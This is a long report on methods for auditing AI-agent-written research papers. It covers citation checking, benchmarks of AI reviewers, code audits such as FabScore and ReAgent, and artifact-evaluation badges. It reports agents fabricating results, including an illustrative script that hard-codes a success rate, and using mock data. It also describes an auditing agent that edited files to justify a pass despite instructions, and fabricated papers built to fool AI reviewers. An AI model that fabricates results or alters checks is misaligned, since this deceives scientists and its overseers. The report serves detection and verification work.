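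Accuracy on abstracts may not carry over to full papers. SciFact, a 2020 benchmark, pairs expert-written claims with abstracts, which are short and state the main finding plainly. In a full paper, the checker must first find the right passage. The older models in Peerify could read only 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so they often judged a claim without the relevant evidence in their input. DeepSciVerify starts with the abstract and moves on to passages from the full text if the abstract isn't enough. This saves time, but in the walking example, a checker that stopped at the abstract would never reach the Methods section.

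*RefVerifier* (2026) separates search errors from reading errors by testing models on 100 claims, once with the relevant passages supplied and once with the three passages that RefVerifier's search found. An auditor comparing tools should ask for both results, because a tool that reads well can still fail if its search is poor. RefVerifier's first stage found every claim in the test manuscripts with 95% precision and attributed 86% of them correctly. The other 14% are a problem for any later verdict, since a checker can't judge a claim by reading the wrong paper. A typical manuscript took about 11 minutes.

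### Paywalls, secondary sources and inherited errors

An auditor often can't open the full text. A free preprint may be available, but its numbers can differ from those in the published version. An abstract can confirm or contradict a claim, but if it doesn't mention the finding, the full paper still might. The right verdict is then "not checked", and the audit should state how many citations have that verdict. The scoring instructions in *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, are more lenient. They count a source as supporting a claim if only its title is available and the title suggests that the paper is relevant. By that rule, the walking trial would count as support for almost any statement about walking and blood pressure.

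Papers also repeat findings from other papers. Suppose the introduction to the walking trial says that one in three adults has high blood pressure and cites a survey, and the agent cites the trial for that figure. A support checker would find the sentence and approve the citation, although the trial never measured how common high blood pressure is. The auditor should check the figure in the survey, since the trial paper may have misreported it. If the cited passage cites another work for the finding, the source is probably secondary.

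Finally, the agent may accurately report a source that is wrong. If the trial's 6 mmHg came from a coding error, the citation would pass every check described here. Looking for a retraction or correction helps, but many errors never lead to one. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports that publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the biomedical papers that an audit flagged for fabricated references, and none of those notices dealt with the references. If the paper's conclusion depends on a claim, the auditor may have to examine the source's data or look for an independent study with the same result.

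## What AI reviewers find when they read a paper

An AI reviewer is a language-model system that reads a paper and reports its faults. Statistical checks and citation checks each cover one kind of statement, while an AI reviewer can comment on anything in the text, including the design of the study. An auditor who uses one needs to know its recall and precision.

### From a single prompt to several agents

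The simplest AI reviewer is one call to a language model with the paper attached. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-sentence prompt that told the model to write a report as a journal referee would, and a 978-line prompt with detailed instructions for each kind of error.

Other designs combine several reviews. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a model writes five independent reviews, and a model acting as area chair (the person who weighs the referees' reports at a conference) merges them. The system's balanced accuracy against a machine-learning conference's real decisions was 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. These scores are little evidence of how well the reviewers find errors, since two reviewers can reject the same paper for different reasons, one of which may be wrong.

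The most elaborate AI reviewers use tools. A general coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read files, run Python and download papers while writing its review. Skepthical, from a Cambridge-led team (Zubeldia and colleagues), divides the work among four modules that run at the same time.

- General issues: Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro review the paper separately with the same checklist, and GPT-5.1 merges their reports. GPT-5.4 also reads the paper without a checklist.
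- Mathematics: Gemini extracts the central equations, and Claude checks the transcription and compares standard formulas with their usual form. Computer algebra software then tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, and another program checks the units.
- Numerics: two models from different companies list numerical statements to check, such as a total that should match its column. A program keeps the statements that appear on both lists, a third model rereads each number, and fixed Python functions do the arithmetic.
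- Citations: a model picks up to ten important statements that rely on a source, a program downloads the cited papers from arXiv, and another model compares each statement with its source. A second pass adds up to three statements that look suspicious.

Skepthical takes about 24 minutes to review a 12-page astrophysics paper. It works from the PDF and executes code only to redo the paper's arithmetic, never to run the experiments.

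### One hundred planted errors

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested whether AI models could find errors deliberately planted in research papers. Litvak planted ten in each of ten open-access psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types that ranged from wrong statistics to unjustified causal claims. The first set was too easy for the models, so he made harder ones, often by deleting text instead of changing it. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

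Eleven systems reviewed the papers between March and June 2026, and a language model decided which of their comments matched a planted error. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing services.

| System | Errors found (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 | $0.13 |
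| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | $0.25 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 | $0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together the systems found 93 errors, because different systems miss different ones. Running the same model three times added nothing.

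All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of the researchers' advance registration and their statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. Without that information, a reader can't rule out selective reporting, and a careful referee would ask about it. Missing omissions is a serious weakness when auditing an agent's paper, where likely faults include an unmentioned crash or an undisclosed selection among forty runs. A fixed list of questions, such as how many runs the agent made and which ones it left out, might catch more omissions than a longer general review.

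Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning made about 51 comments per paper and found about seven planted errors in each, so most of its comments were about other things. Some of those other comments probably identify real weaknesses in the original papers, but nobody checked. Systems that found more errors also tended to comment more, and a system that flagged nearly everything could score well on this test.

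Gaps of a few errors between systems mean little in a sample this small. Litvak also spot-checked the matching instead of verifying all 100 errors by hand. He points out that a University of Chicago group planted errors in papers from eight fields and its best system found 71.6% of them, so a rate of about 70% does not seem specific to psychology.

### 357 errors at three levels of severity

Zubeldia and colleagues also measured false alarms. They took 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all too recent to be in the models' training data, and made four versions of each. One version was clean, and the other three each contained four errors, one of each type. The examples below come from the astrophysics papers.

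| Error type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited rate of 14.3% becomes 16.5% | A cited result loses the condition under which it holds | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit |
| Numerics | A ratio of 0.34 becomes 0.35 in the abstract only | A 200-fold speedup now shortens 13 hours to 6 minutes instead of 4 | 14 galaxies become 140 in the abstract only |
| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A sum becomes a product | A mass is added to a pure number |
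| General | "Effect" becomes "affect" | A sentence cites preliminary checks that appear nowhere else | The abstract contradicts the results |

One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors. Three AI judges from different companies decided whether each review had identified each error. The table shows the share of errors that the twelve systems found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citation errors | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citation errors |
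|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 71% | 47% | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61% | 18% | 81% | 58% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61% | 27% | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 61% | 22% | 64% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53% | 21% | 72% | 58% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 41% | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37% | 11% | 51% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 37% | 9% | 44% | 13% |
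| Claude Code, short prompt | 29% | 9% | 34% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 12% | 4% | 11% | 0% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 2% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The totals for the first ten systems are uncertain by 5 to 9 percentage points either way. The last two are small open models trained for reviewing or error detection, and they found almost nothing, even in machine learning.

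The instructions mattered about as much as the model. With the same model and tools, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the short prompt and 61% with the long one. It read the PDF and replied when given the short prompt, but the long one led it to write 21 Python scripts to check calculations. With those checks, it found 91% of the numerical errors, the highest rate of any system.

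Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical always retrieves its sources, and it found far more of the citation errors in astrophysics. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better and anyone familiar with the field could spot more of the errors. An auditor should therefore check the AI reviewer's log to see whether it opened the sources. If it judged the citations from memory, the auditor should trust its verdicts on recent or obscure papers less.

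Skepthical leads overall in astrophysics, finding 71% of the errors, but GPT-5.5 found a statistically indistinguishable 69% with a shorter version of the detailed prompt. An auditor with one good model and careful instructions can apparently get most of the benefit. Even the strongest systems missed many subtle errors. Skepthical and the long-prompt versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code found only 57% to 73% of them.

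To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues calculated the share of flags on the clean copies that were clearly wrong. In astrophysics, it was below 9% for every system except the two small models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for six of the other nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the three single models with the long prompt. About three of Skepthical's 106 flags in astrophysics were clearly false, as were about four of its 99 in machine learning. These rates are shares of flags, not of sound claims, so they can't be used as $f$ in the precision formula at the start of this report.

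Flags about mathematics are the ones to check first. In pooled results from the stronger systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

The low false-alarm rates are less reliable than the detection rates. A model first discarded comments that were tentative or open to interpretation, and ambiguous flags did not count as false. The judges agreed only moderately on whether a general complaint was valid. Skepthical may also have had an advantage, because its own mathematics module decided whether the mathematics flags were correct. For detection, the team compared the AI judges' verdicts with a person's on only one paper.

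### Scientists judge reviews of Nature-family papers

Real papers contain faults that nobody would think to plant. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours individually judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. Some criticisms came from the journals' referees and the rest from agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could read the manuscript, the supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web.

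A scientist in the same subfield judged whether each criticism was correct. The scientist then rated the significance of each correct criticism from 0 to 2 and, if it had at least some significance, judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported. The scientists also named the best and worst human referee for each paper.

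| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Sufficient evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human referee on the combined measure, but about one in seven of its criticisms was wrong. The review format may explain part of its lead. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to attach supporting quotations, while human referees made nearly nine on average and often included minor points. The limit forced the AI reviewers to leave out their weaker points, though Kim and colleagues consider it a stricter standard. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its correctness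 86% of the time but on its significance only 60%.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human referee had raised, and 82% of those were correct. An AI review can therefore add valid points even after competent people have read the paper.

The scientists' comments explain many of the bad criticisms. The most frequent complaint was that the AI reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2, for example, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing its full fitting details, which the collaboration at CERN routinely keeps internal. In 37 comments, scientists noted that the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript described the correction and gave its equation.

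Together with Litvak's results, this makes omissions the weak point of AI reviewers, which overlook real ones and report false ones. The false reports are easy to check, because the auditor only has to search the paper and its supplement for the supposedly missing item.

Kim and colleagues also built PeerReview Bench, which replaces the scientists with an AI judge so that others can test newer models without 469 hours of expert work. The judge agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. The benchmark covers 78 papers and measures precision, the share of an AI reviewer's criticisms that meet all three standards, and recall, the share of the human referees' good criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises.

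Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 75% and a recall of 38%, while GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 27%. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms per paper to 15, its recall rose to 42% and its precision did not fall. However, recall here means agreement with human referees, who also miss errors, and only about 26% of one referee's criticisms had a counterpart in another's report on the same paper.

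### Machine-written manuscripts

Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, tested AI reviewers on papers by research agents. They turned eight award-winning papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025 into specifications and gave these to six research systems. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, eight of which were too short to review. The other 37 went through the automated review of a conference for AI-written research, where three AI reviewers assessed each one. The review accepted ten manuscripts, five of them by one system, Agent Laboratory.

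Three experienced human reviewers then assessed each of the ten papers, knowing that AI systems had written them. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. Their overall ratings correlated only weakly with those of the AI reviewers (0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation), although ten papers are too few to say much about that.

The abstract describes the 59% as a share of the automated acceptances, which is impossible with ten papers, while the results section gives it as a share of the human reviews. Three reviews of each paper make 30, but 17 of 30 is 57% and 18 of 30 is 60%, so neither matches. One missing review would explain the figure, since 17 of 29 is 59%. The category is also broad, because it includes exaggerated conclusions as well as invented results.

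Most of the systems ran on GPT-4o or similarly old models, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but the result for one of the six, CycleResearcher, is still informative. CycleResearcher writes papers without running any experiments, yet the human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its papers, the lowest rate among the four systems with accepted papers. Some of the source papers were position papers, so CycleResearcher's accepted manuscripts may have contained few results. If they did contain results, the human reviewers failed to notice in most of their reviews that no experiments had produced them.

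A harsh AI reviewer may still be poor at telling good papers from bad ones. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the AI Scientist's built-in reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts the system had written, but it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that human reviewers had accepted.

### Planted errors, real errors and experiments that never ran

Planted errors make it possible to measure recall, because the tester knows how many there are. But the tester also chooses them, and nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. Studies of real errors can show how often a reviewer's complaints are right, but not how many faults everyone missed. In *YouRA* (2026), for example, people confirmed 203 of 270 flags that an automated check had raised on machine-written papers. Precision was 90% for invented methods, 75% for faked results and 52% for non-existent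 citations.

Planted errors also tend to be easier to find than invented results, because they usually contradict the rest of the paper, the literature or common knowledge. When Zubeldia and colleagues changed 14 galaxies to 140 in an abstract, the number in the body of the paper was still 14. Invented results can agree with each other throughout a paper, so an auditor shouldn't expect the detection rates of 70% or 80% found for planted errors to hold for invented experiments.

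If one agent runs an experiment and another makes up the same numbers, they can submit identical papers. A reviewer who has only the text cannot tell which agent ran the experiment. The reviewer can find signs of invention only if the text contains an error, such as an impossible mean or a training time too short for the model described. Even then, the error is a reason to ask for the logs and doesn't prove that the experiment never happened.

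Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites what appear to be updated figures from the same research, with accuracy of 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records of the work. It also describes a study called BadScientist, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers under the conditions most favourable to the deception. In another comparison, AI reviews covered only 13.8% of the fabrications that an audit of the code had found.

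AI reviewers can do better when they have more than the text. In 28 comments, the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study praised them for opening the submitted code. GPT-5.2 opened the code for a paper on neural networks for quantum physics and pointed out that the formula in the text did not match the written algorithm, so readers could not tell which version the researchers had used. The scientist who judged this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not regularly reading code when reviewing because it takes too long.

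## Comparing the paper with its code

An auditor who has the code can check whether the paper describes the experiment the agent ran. Most of this work is reading the code, which should come before any rerun, because a script that prints a hard-coded accuracy will print the same number every time.

### Reading a repository

A repository is the project folder that holds the code, settings and saved results. The procedure below draws on *FabScore*'s instructions for its auditing agent and on lessons from other audits.

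1. List the claims. For each reported result, note the dataset, method, metric and settings that the paper gives for it. FabScore lists only results and skips settings such as the number of seeds, so an auditor working by hand should add the paper's statements about its method.
2. Find the code behind each claim. Start from the saved result or the script that builds the table and work backwards to the function that computes the number, then to the model and the data. Starting from a likely file name is riskier, because a repository can contain code that no experiment uses.
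3. Read that code for the faults in the table below.
4. Check the fallbacks, which are branches that run only when something fails. One research agent's code switched to a different language model if the intended one failed to load. Only the log can show whether such a branch ran.
5. Run whatever reading can't settle, using the smallest command that tests the claim, on a copy of the repository.
6. Write down a verdict for each claim, with the file and line that support it. A saved image of a figure is not enough, because the agent may have made it in some other way. The auditor needs the data behind the figure.

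| Fault | What it looks like in the code |
|---|---|
| Hard-coded result | A metric that is a constant, or that comes from a random-number generator |
| Missing or unused module | No function matches the component in the paper, or one exists but nothing calls it |
| Mock data | A function that generates records, often in a branch that runs after a failed download |
| Altered settings | Fewer examples, training steps or seeds than the paper states |
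| Leakage | Training or model selection that reads the test labels, or a solution that opens the answer file, which Meng and Pfister also check for |

Altered settings are easy to overlook. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported a correlation of 0.66 for its explanation of how a language model completes acronyms. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the only trace was a `[:20]` in one loop. A rerun on the full dataset gave 0.72.

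The copy in step 5 keeps the auditor from altering the evidence. In early tests by Bai and colleagues, their auditing agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. They restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes.

### One claim from start to verdict

Submission 220 to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written papers, reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% for a method named BiCA. It defines the success rate as the share of episodes (attempts at the task) that reach the goal within a step limit. To support the claim, the code would have to run episodes, check whether each reached the goal, and count the successes.

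FabScore's audit found that the evaluation script does none of this. It sets a base success rate of 0.85 and adds random variation. A simplified version, with an invented spread and number of runs, looks like this:

```python
base_success = 0.85
rates = np.random.normal(base_success, 0.045, size=10)
print(rates.mean(), rates.std())
```

Running these lines usually gives a mean between 82% and 88% with a spread of a few points, so a rerun would seem to confirm the paper. The spread looks like the ordinary variation between runs of a real experiment.

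Before reaching a verdict, an auditor should look for another script that runs real episodes and could have produced the 85.5%, and check whether the paper states that its success rates are simulated. Either finding would change the verdict.

FabScore classifies this as "experiment fabrication" because the random generator replaces the measurement, not a dataset, and the reported number matches the script's output. The auditor should check every other number that comes from the same function. If the script also makes up the rival methods' success rates, the paper's comparison has no support.

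### FabScore

FabScore automates this procedure in four stages. A coding agent extracts the numerical results and figure labels from the paper, reads the code for conflicts with them, runs the code to check any claims that reading did not settle, and gives each claim one of six verdicts.

- Verified: the code, saved files or a new run support the claim.
- Data fabrication: the code uses different data from the data in the paper.
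- Experiment fabrication: the code follows a different procedure.
- Result fabrication: the data and procedure match, but the number does not.
- No code files: the repository contains nothing relevant to the claim.
- Insufficient evidence: the repository contains something relevant, but not enough to decide.

If more than one kind of fabrication applies, the claim gets the label for the earliest stage, in the order data, experiment, result.

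FabScore uses "fabrication" for any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, whatever the cause, including a wrong formula or a script that crashes because of a basic programming mistake. The verdict therefore doesn't imply that the agent meant to deceive anyone. An auditor who quotes FabScore's rates should explain this, and "mismatch" is a safer word in an audit report.

The FabScore team applied the framework to 144 papers with available code. Some were produced by the automated research systems AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS, which date from 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. The others are Agents4Science submissions, most of which involved more human help. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that only 23.3% of the conference's 253 complete submissions claimed at least 95% AI involvement at every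 stage.

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Mismatched | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
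| All | 144 | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | 47.9% |

The overall rate of 21.2% is a poor guess for any particular agent because the rates vary widely. FabScore found no data mismatches in AI Scientist's papers, probably because that system edits an existing codebase and uses fixed datasets. MLR-Agent starts without a template, and FARS, the newest system, uses several cooperating agents. The systems differ in too many ways to say which feature explains the differences in their rates.

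An AI model then sorted the 1,479 mismatches by cause. The table lists the main causes within each type.

| Type | Mismatches | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 99 | Mock data in place of real data (64.6%); wrong or non-existent dataset (21.2%); figures that conflict with the data files (14.1%) |
| Experiment | 1,174 | Simulated or hard-coded values in place of part of the experiment (44.6%); wrong formula or metric (24.0%); steps that differ from the paper (18.8%); unavailable model or dataset (3.8%); bug (3.5%) |
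| Result | 206 | Conflict with saved logs (85.9%); conflict with a rerun (10.2%); impossible value (2.9%) |

About four in five of the 1,479 mismatches are of the experiment type, and only about 21 are results that a rerun contradicted. Running the code also exposed some of the others, such as crashes, but the table suggests that an auditor with limited time should start by reading.

### How reliable FabScore's verdicts are

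Six people with AI research experience checked every mismatch that FabScore reported in 30 of the papers. Each mismatch went to two of them, who agreed on a verdict. The team ran FabScore on these papers with two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches reported | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the checkers | 142 | 270 |
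| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Correct type, among those confirmed | 83.8% | 92.2% |

The team chose Claude Code for the full study because of its precision. They did not measure recall, which would have required finding every mismatch in a paper by hand. In the table, Codex has 270 confirmed mismatches in the same 30 papers, so if the two agents extracted the same claims, Claude Code's recall was at most 142 out of 270, or 53%. The agents may have split the papers into claims differently, which would make this comparison rough, but the 21.2% rate is probably too low.

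Codex could be the better choice for an auditor who plans to check every alarm, because it found 128 more real mismatches, though it also raised 65 more false alarms. In 54 of its 67 false alarms, it labelled a claim as experiment fabrication when the checkers found too little evidence to decide. Better instructions about missing evidence might remove most of these false alarms.

The checkers saw FabScore's verdict and explanation while judging each claim, which may have made them more likely to agree.

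FabScore's audit of the Agents4Science papers found 1,027 mismatches in 38 of them and is the source of the 13.8% coverage by AI reviews mentioned in the previous section. The conference's three AI reviewers criticised 51.9% of the data mismatches and 32.5% of the result mismatches, but only 10.2% of the experiment mismatches. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 63.3% relied on contradictions within the paper and 4.1% (two reviews) on a comparison with code.

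### Right number, wrong method

A repository can reproduce a paper's numbers with a method the paper doesn't describe. *Beyond the Text*, the paper on the auditing system ReAgent, measures how often this happens in the work of AutoSOTA, a research system that has released 188 repositories. The ReAgent team excluded 92 of them, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, ten because the code was missing and three because the report was missing.

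A manual audit of the remaining 96 found 28 with at least one inconsistency visible without running the code. The most common was an implementation that differed substantially from the description (ten repositories), followed by leakage (seven). Only one repository had hard-coded results and none used a fabricated dataset. Both faults are common in FabScore's papers, so the mix of faults evidently depends on the agent.

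Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in 33 repositories, but eight of them still had an inconsistency between paper and code. An auditor who only reran the code would have passed all eight. One AutoSOTA paper on estimating treatment effects has this kind of fault. It attributes a fall in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a new input, each person's estimated chance of receiving the treatment, but the evaluation code uses a different technique. Even if the improvement is real, the paper gives the wrong reason for it.

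The team compared ReAgent with Codex and with a static checker adapted from Luo and colleagues' auditor. All three used GPT-5.4. The number of repositories flagged and the precision can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Method | Repositories flagged | Inconsistent ones found (of 28) | Precision | Static accuracy | Accuracy after running code | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
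| Static checker | 94 | 28 | 30% | 31% | not tested | not tested |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 29% | 42% | 79% | 35% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 59% | 78% | 91% | 71% |

The static checker flagged nearly every repository, so it caught all the inconsistent ones. ReAgent's static accuracy was 78%, only seven points above what a checker would get by flagging nothing, and about two in five of its flags were wrong. It still did much better than Codex. Before reading any code, ReAgent writes a structured record of each claim, including the dataset, metric, settings and reported value, and then looks for the code that matches it. That step may explain much of the difference, since ReAgent and Codex used the same model.

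ReAgent also caught seven of the eight repositories that reproduced their numbers with the wrong method. These results depend on the manual audit, in which three Claude models proposed possible faults and three of the researchers checked them. The researchers also inspected repositories where the models had found nothing, but a repository would still count as clean if everyone missed its faults.

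### How many mismatches auditors miss

ReAgent's recall of 82% is for whole repositories, so flagging a faulty repository for the wrong reason counts as a success. Recall for individual mismatches is probably lower. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches from GitHub complaints and published reproduction attempts. They gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked for a list of mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found only 46.7%.

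Models did better on 543 planted mismatches. GPT-5 found 70.0% of them, but it had also written the mismatches itself. Recall fell as the paper and code got longer, so an auditor may find more mismatches by giving a model one claim and the relevant files at a time. The models could not search the files or run code, so a coding agent, which can do both, might find more.

The hardest mismatches to find were steps that the code performs but the paper omits. A model can look for each of the paper's steps in the code, but the code also contains many details that no paper needs to mention, so the model has to decide which omissions matter. To catch these omissions, an auditor can also list the main steps of the code and check that the paper describes each one.

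To measure precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' additional findings on 20 papers and combined the correct ones with the known mismatches, for a total of 129. GPT-5 had 88.0% precision and 51.2% recall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 94.6% and 41.1%. Even these recall figures are probably too high, because the 129 include only mismatches that a model or an earlier reader had found. The researchers warn against using such tools as the sole judge of a paper and point out that many mismatches have harmless causes, such as a code update after publication.

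Bai and colleagues compared MechEvalAgent, an auditing agent that runs on Claude Code, with human experts on 30 projects about the internal workings of AI models. A research agent produced 20 of the projects and people produced the other 10. For every project, MechEvalAgent and one expert each filled in the same pass-or-fail checklist on whether the evidence supports the claims, whether the results can be reproduced and whether they hold in new settings.

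The agent caught 67 (77%) of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 others. In one of the 20 problems it missed, a paper gave a score of +0.13 for one part of a model as if it applied to the full task, but the score came from translation alone.

Not all of the 51 extra findings are errors in the research. Much of the disagreement was about repeated code, which the agent marked as a fault but the experts considered acceptable. The team also ran each check three times and counted it as failed if any run failed, which increases the number of reported failures. The experts rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but all three experts were among the study's authors.

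When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, or gave it only the report, its agreement with the experts fell from more than 80% to about 45%. The drop is partly due to the checklist, which includes questions that nobody can answer properly without running the code.

### The Agents4Science code audits

Agents4Science had Claude Code audit the submitted repositories. Its *Paper Submissions* page lists all the submissions with their audit results and review scores. The audit results show how useful such an audit can be and how it can go wrong.

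Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 covers BadScientist, the study of fabricated papers mentioned in the previous section. Claude Code rated the submission high risk, mainly because it contained no experimental results, only a link to an anonymous website. It also found no code that calculates the acceptance rates reported in the paper from the individual reviews. An auditor can use both findings to decide which files to request.

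However, one of the critical problems Claude Code listed was that GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini do not exist. All four are real OpenAI models, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's three AI reviewers. The auditing model apparently relied on its outdated memory. The same mistake in FabScore could lead to a false verdict, because its rules count reported use of a model that never existed as experiment fabrication. An auditor should look up unfamiliar models and datasets before calling them invented.

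Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 rates it medium risk because the code works but depends on a commercial service and lacks the experimental data. The *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 raises greater concerns because the study has only one participant, although the code does what the paper describes. Both reports are dated 2024, a year before the conference. This error doesn't affect the findings, but it shows that automated audits need checking too.

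*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes an accepted paper from the same team and reports that it passed "correctness checks and a code audit". It's hard to know how much weight to give such a pass, since FabScore found mismatches in 16 of the 27 accepted papers that had code available.

### Claims that nobody can verify

If a result file is missing but the repository contains a script that could create it, FabScore's instructions tell the agent to run the script before giving a verdict. If that fails, the auditor should mark the claim as unverifiable, give the reason, and ask for the missing file.

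One AutoSOTA paper reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent's rerun gave 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation. ReAgent recorded the claim as blocked, and a working model file might still confirm it.

An audit should also report how many claims it could not verify, because they can affect how mismatch rates should be interpreted. FabScore found that 11.7% of the claims in accepted Agents4Science papers were mismatched, compared with 53.6% in rejected ones, but 68.5% of the accepted papers' claims were unverifiable. Even if every verdict is correct, the true share of mismatches in the accepted papers could be anywhere from 11.7% to 80.2%. Among the claims FabScore could check, 37% were mismatched in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones.

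These figures exclude papers without code. FabScore covered the 27 of the conference's 48 accepted papers that had code available. The ReAgent team also set aside nearly half of the AutoSOTA repositories, so their finding that 28 of 96 were inconsistent may not hold for the rest.

If unverifiable claims carried no penalty, an agent or the people submitting its work could avoid a bad verdict by leaving out the code. A conference or employer should therefore decide before the audit which claims need working code and data, and reject a paper whose main result lacks them. The audit can still describe that result as "not verified" rather than fabricated.

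## Running the experiments again

After reading the code, an auditor can rerun it to check whether it produces the reported numbers. Computer science conferences already organise such reruns for some of the papers they accept.

### Artifact evaluation and its badges

In artifact evaluation, a committee examines the code and data behind an accepted paper, and the publisher prints a badge on the paper for each standard it meets. Many conferences use the badges of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and sysartifacts' *Badges* defines some of them for computer-systems conferences.

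| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put the code or data in a permanent public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated, Functional | The artifacts are documented, complete and consistent with the paper, and they run |
| Artifacts Evaluated, Reusable | The artifacts are functional, and others can easily build on them |
| Results Reproduced | Other people obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts |
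| Results Replicated | Other people obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts |

Only the last two badges concern the results. The programming-language conference OOPSLA awards the Available badge without any evaluation, and a Functional badge means the code runs but doesn't certify that its numbers match the paper's. According to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, Results Reproduced requires committee members to obtain the main results themselves, within an allowed tolerance, on the same or a comparable setup.

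The lack of this badge is weak evidence against a paper. cTuning, which published reviewing rules for the 2023 computer-architecture conference MICRO, points out that retraining a deep-learning model can take weeks or months, so a committee can't award the badge to every artifact. Older ACM badges still use the earlier meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated", because ACM swapped the two in 2020 without updating documents that already had badges (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*).

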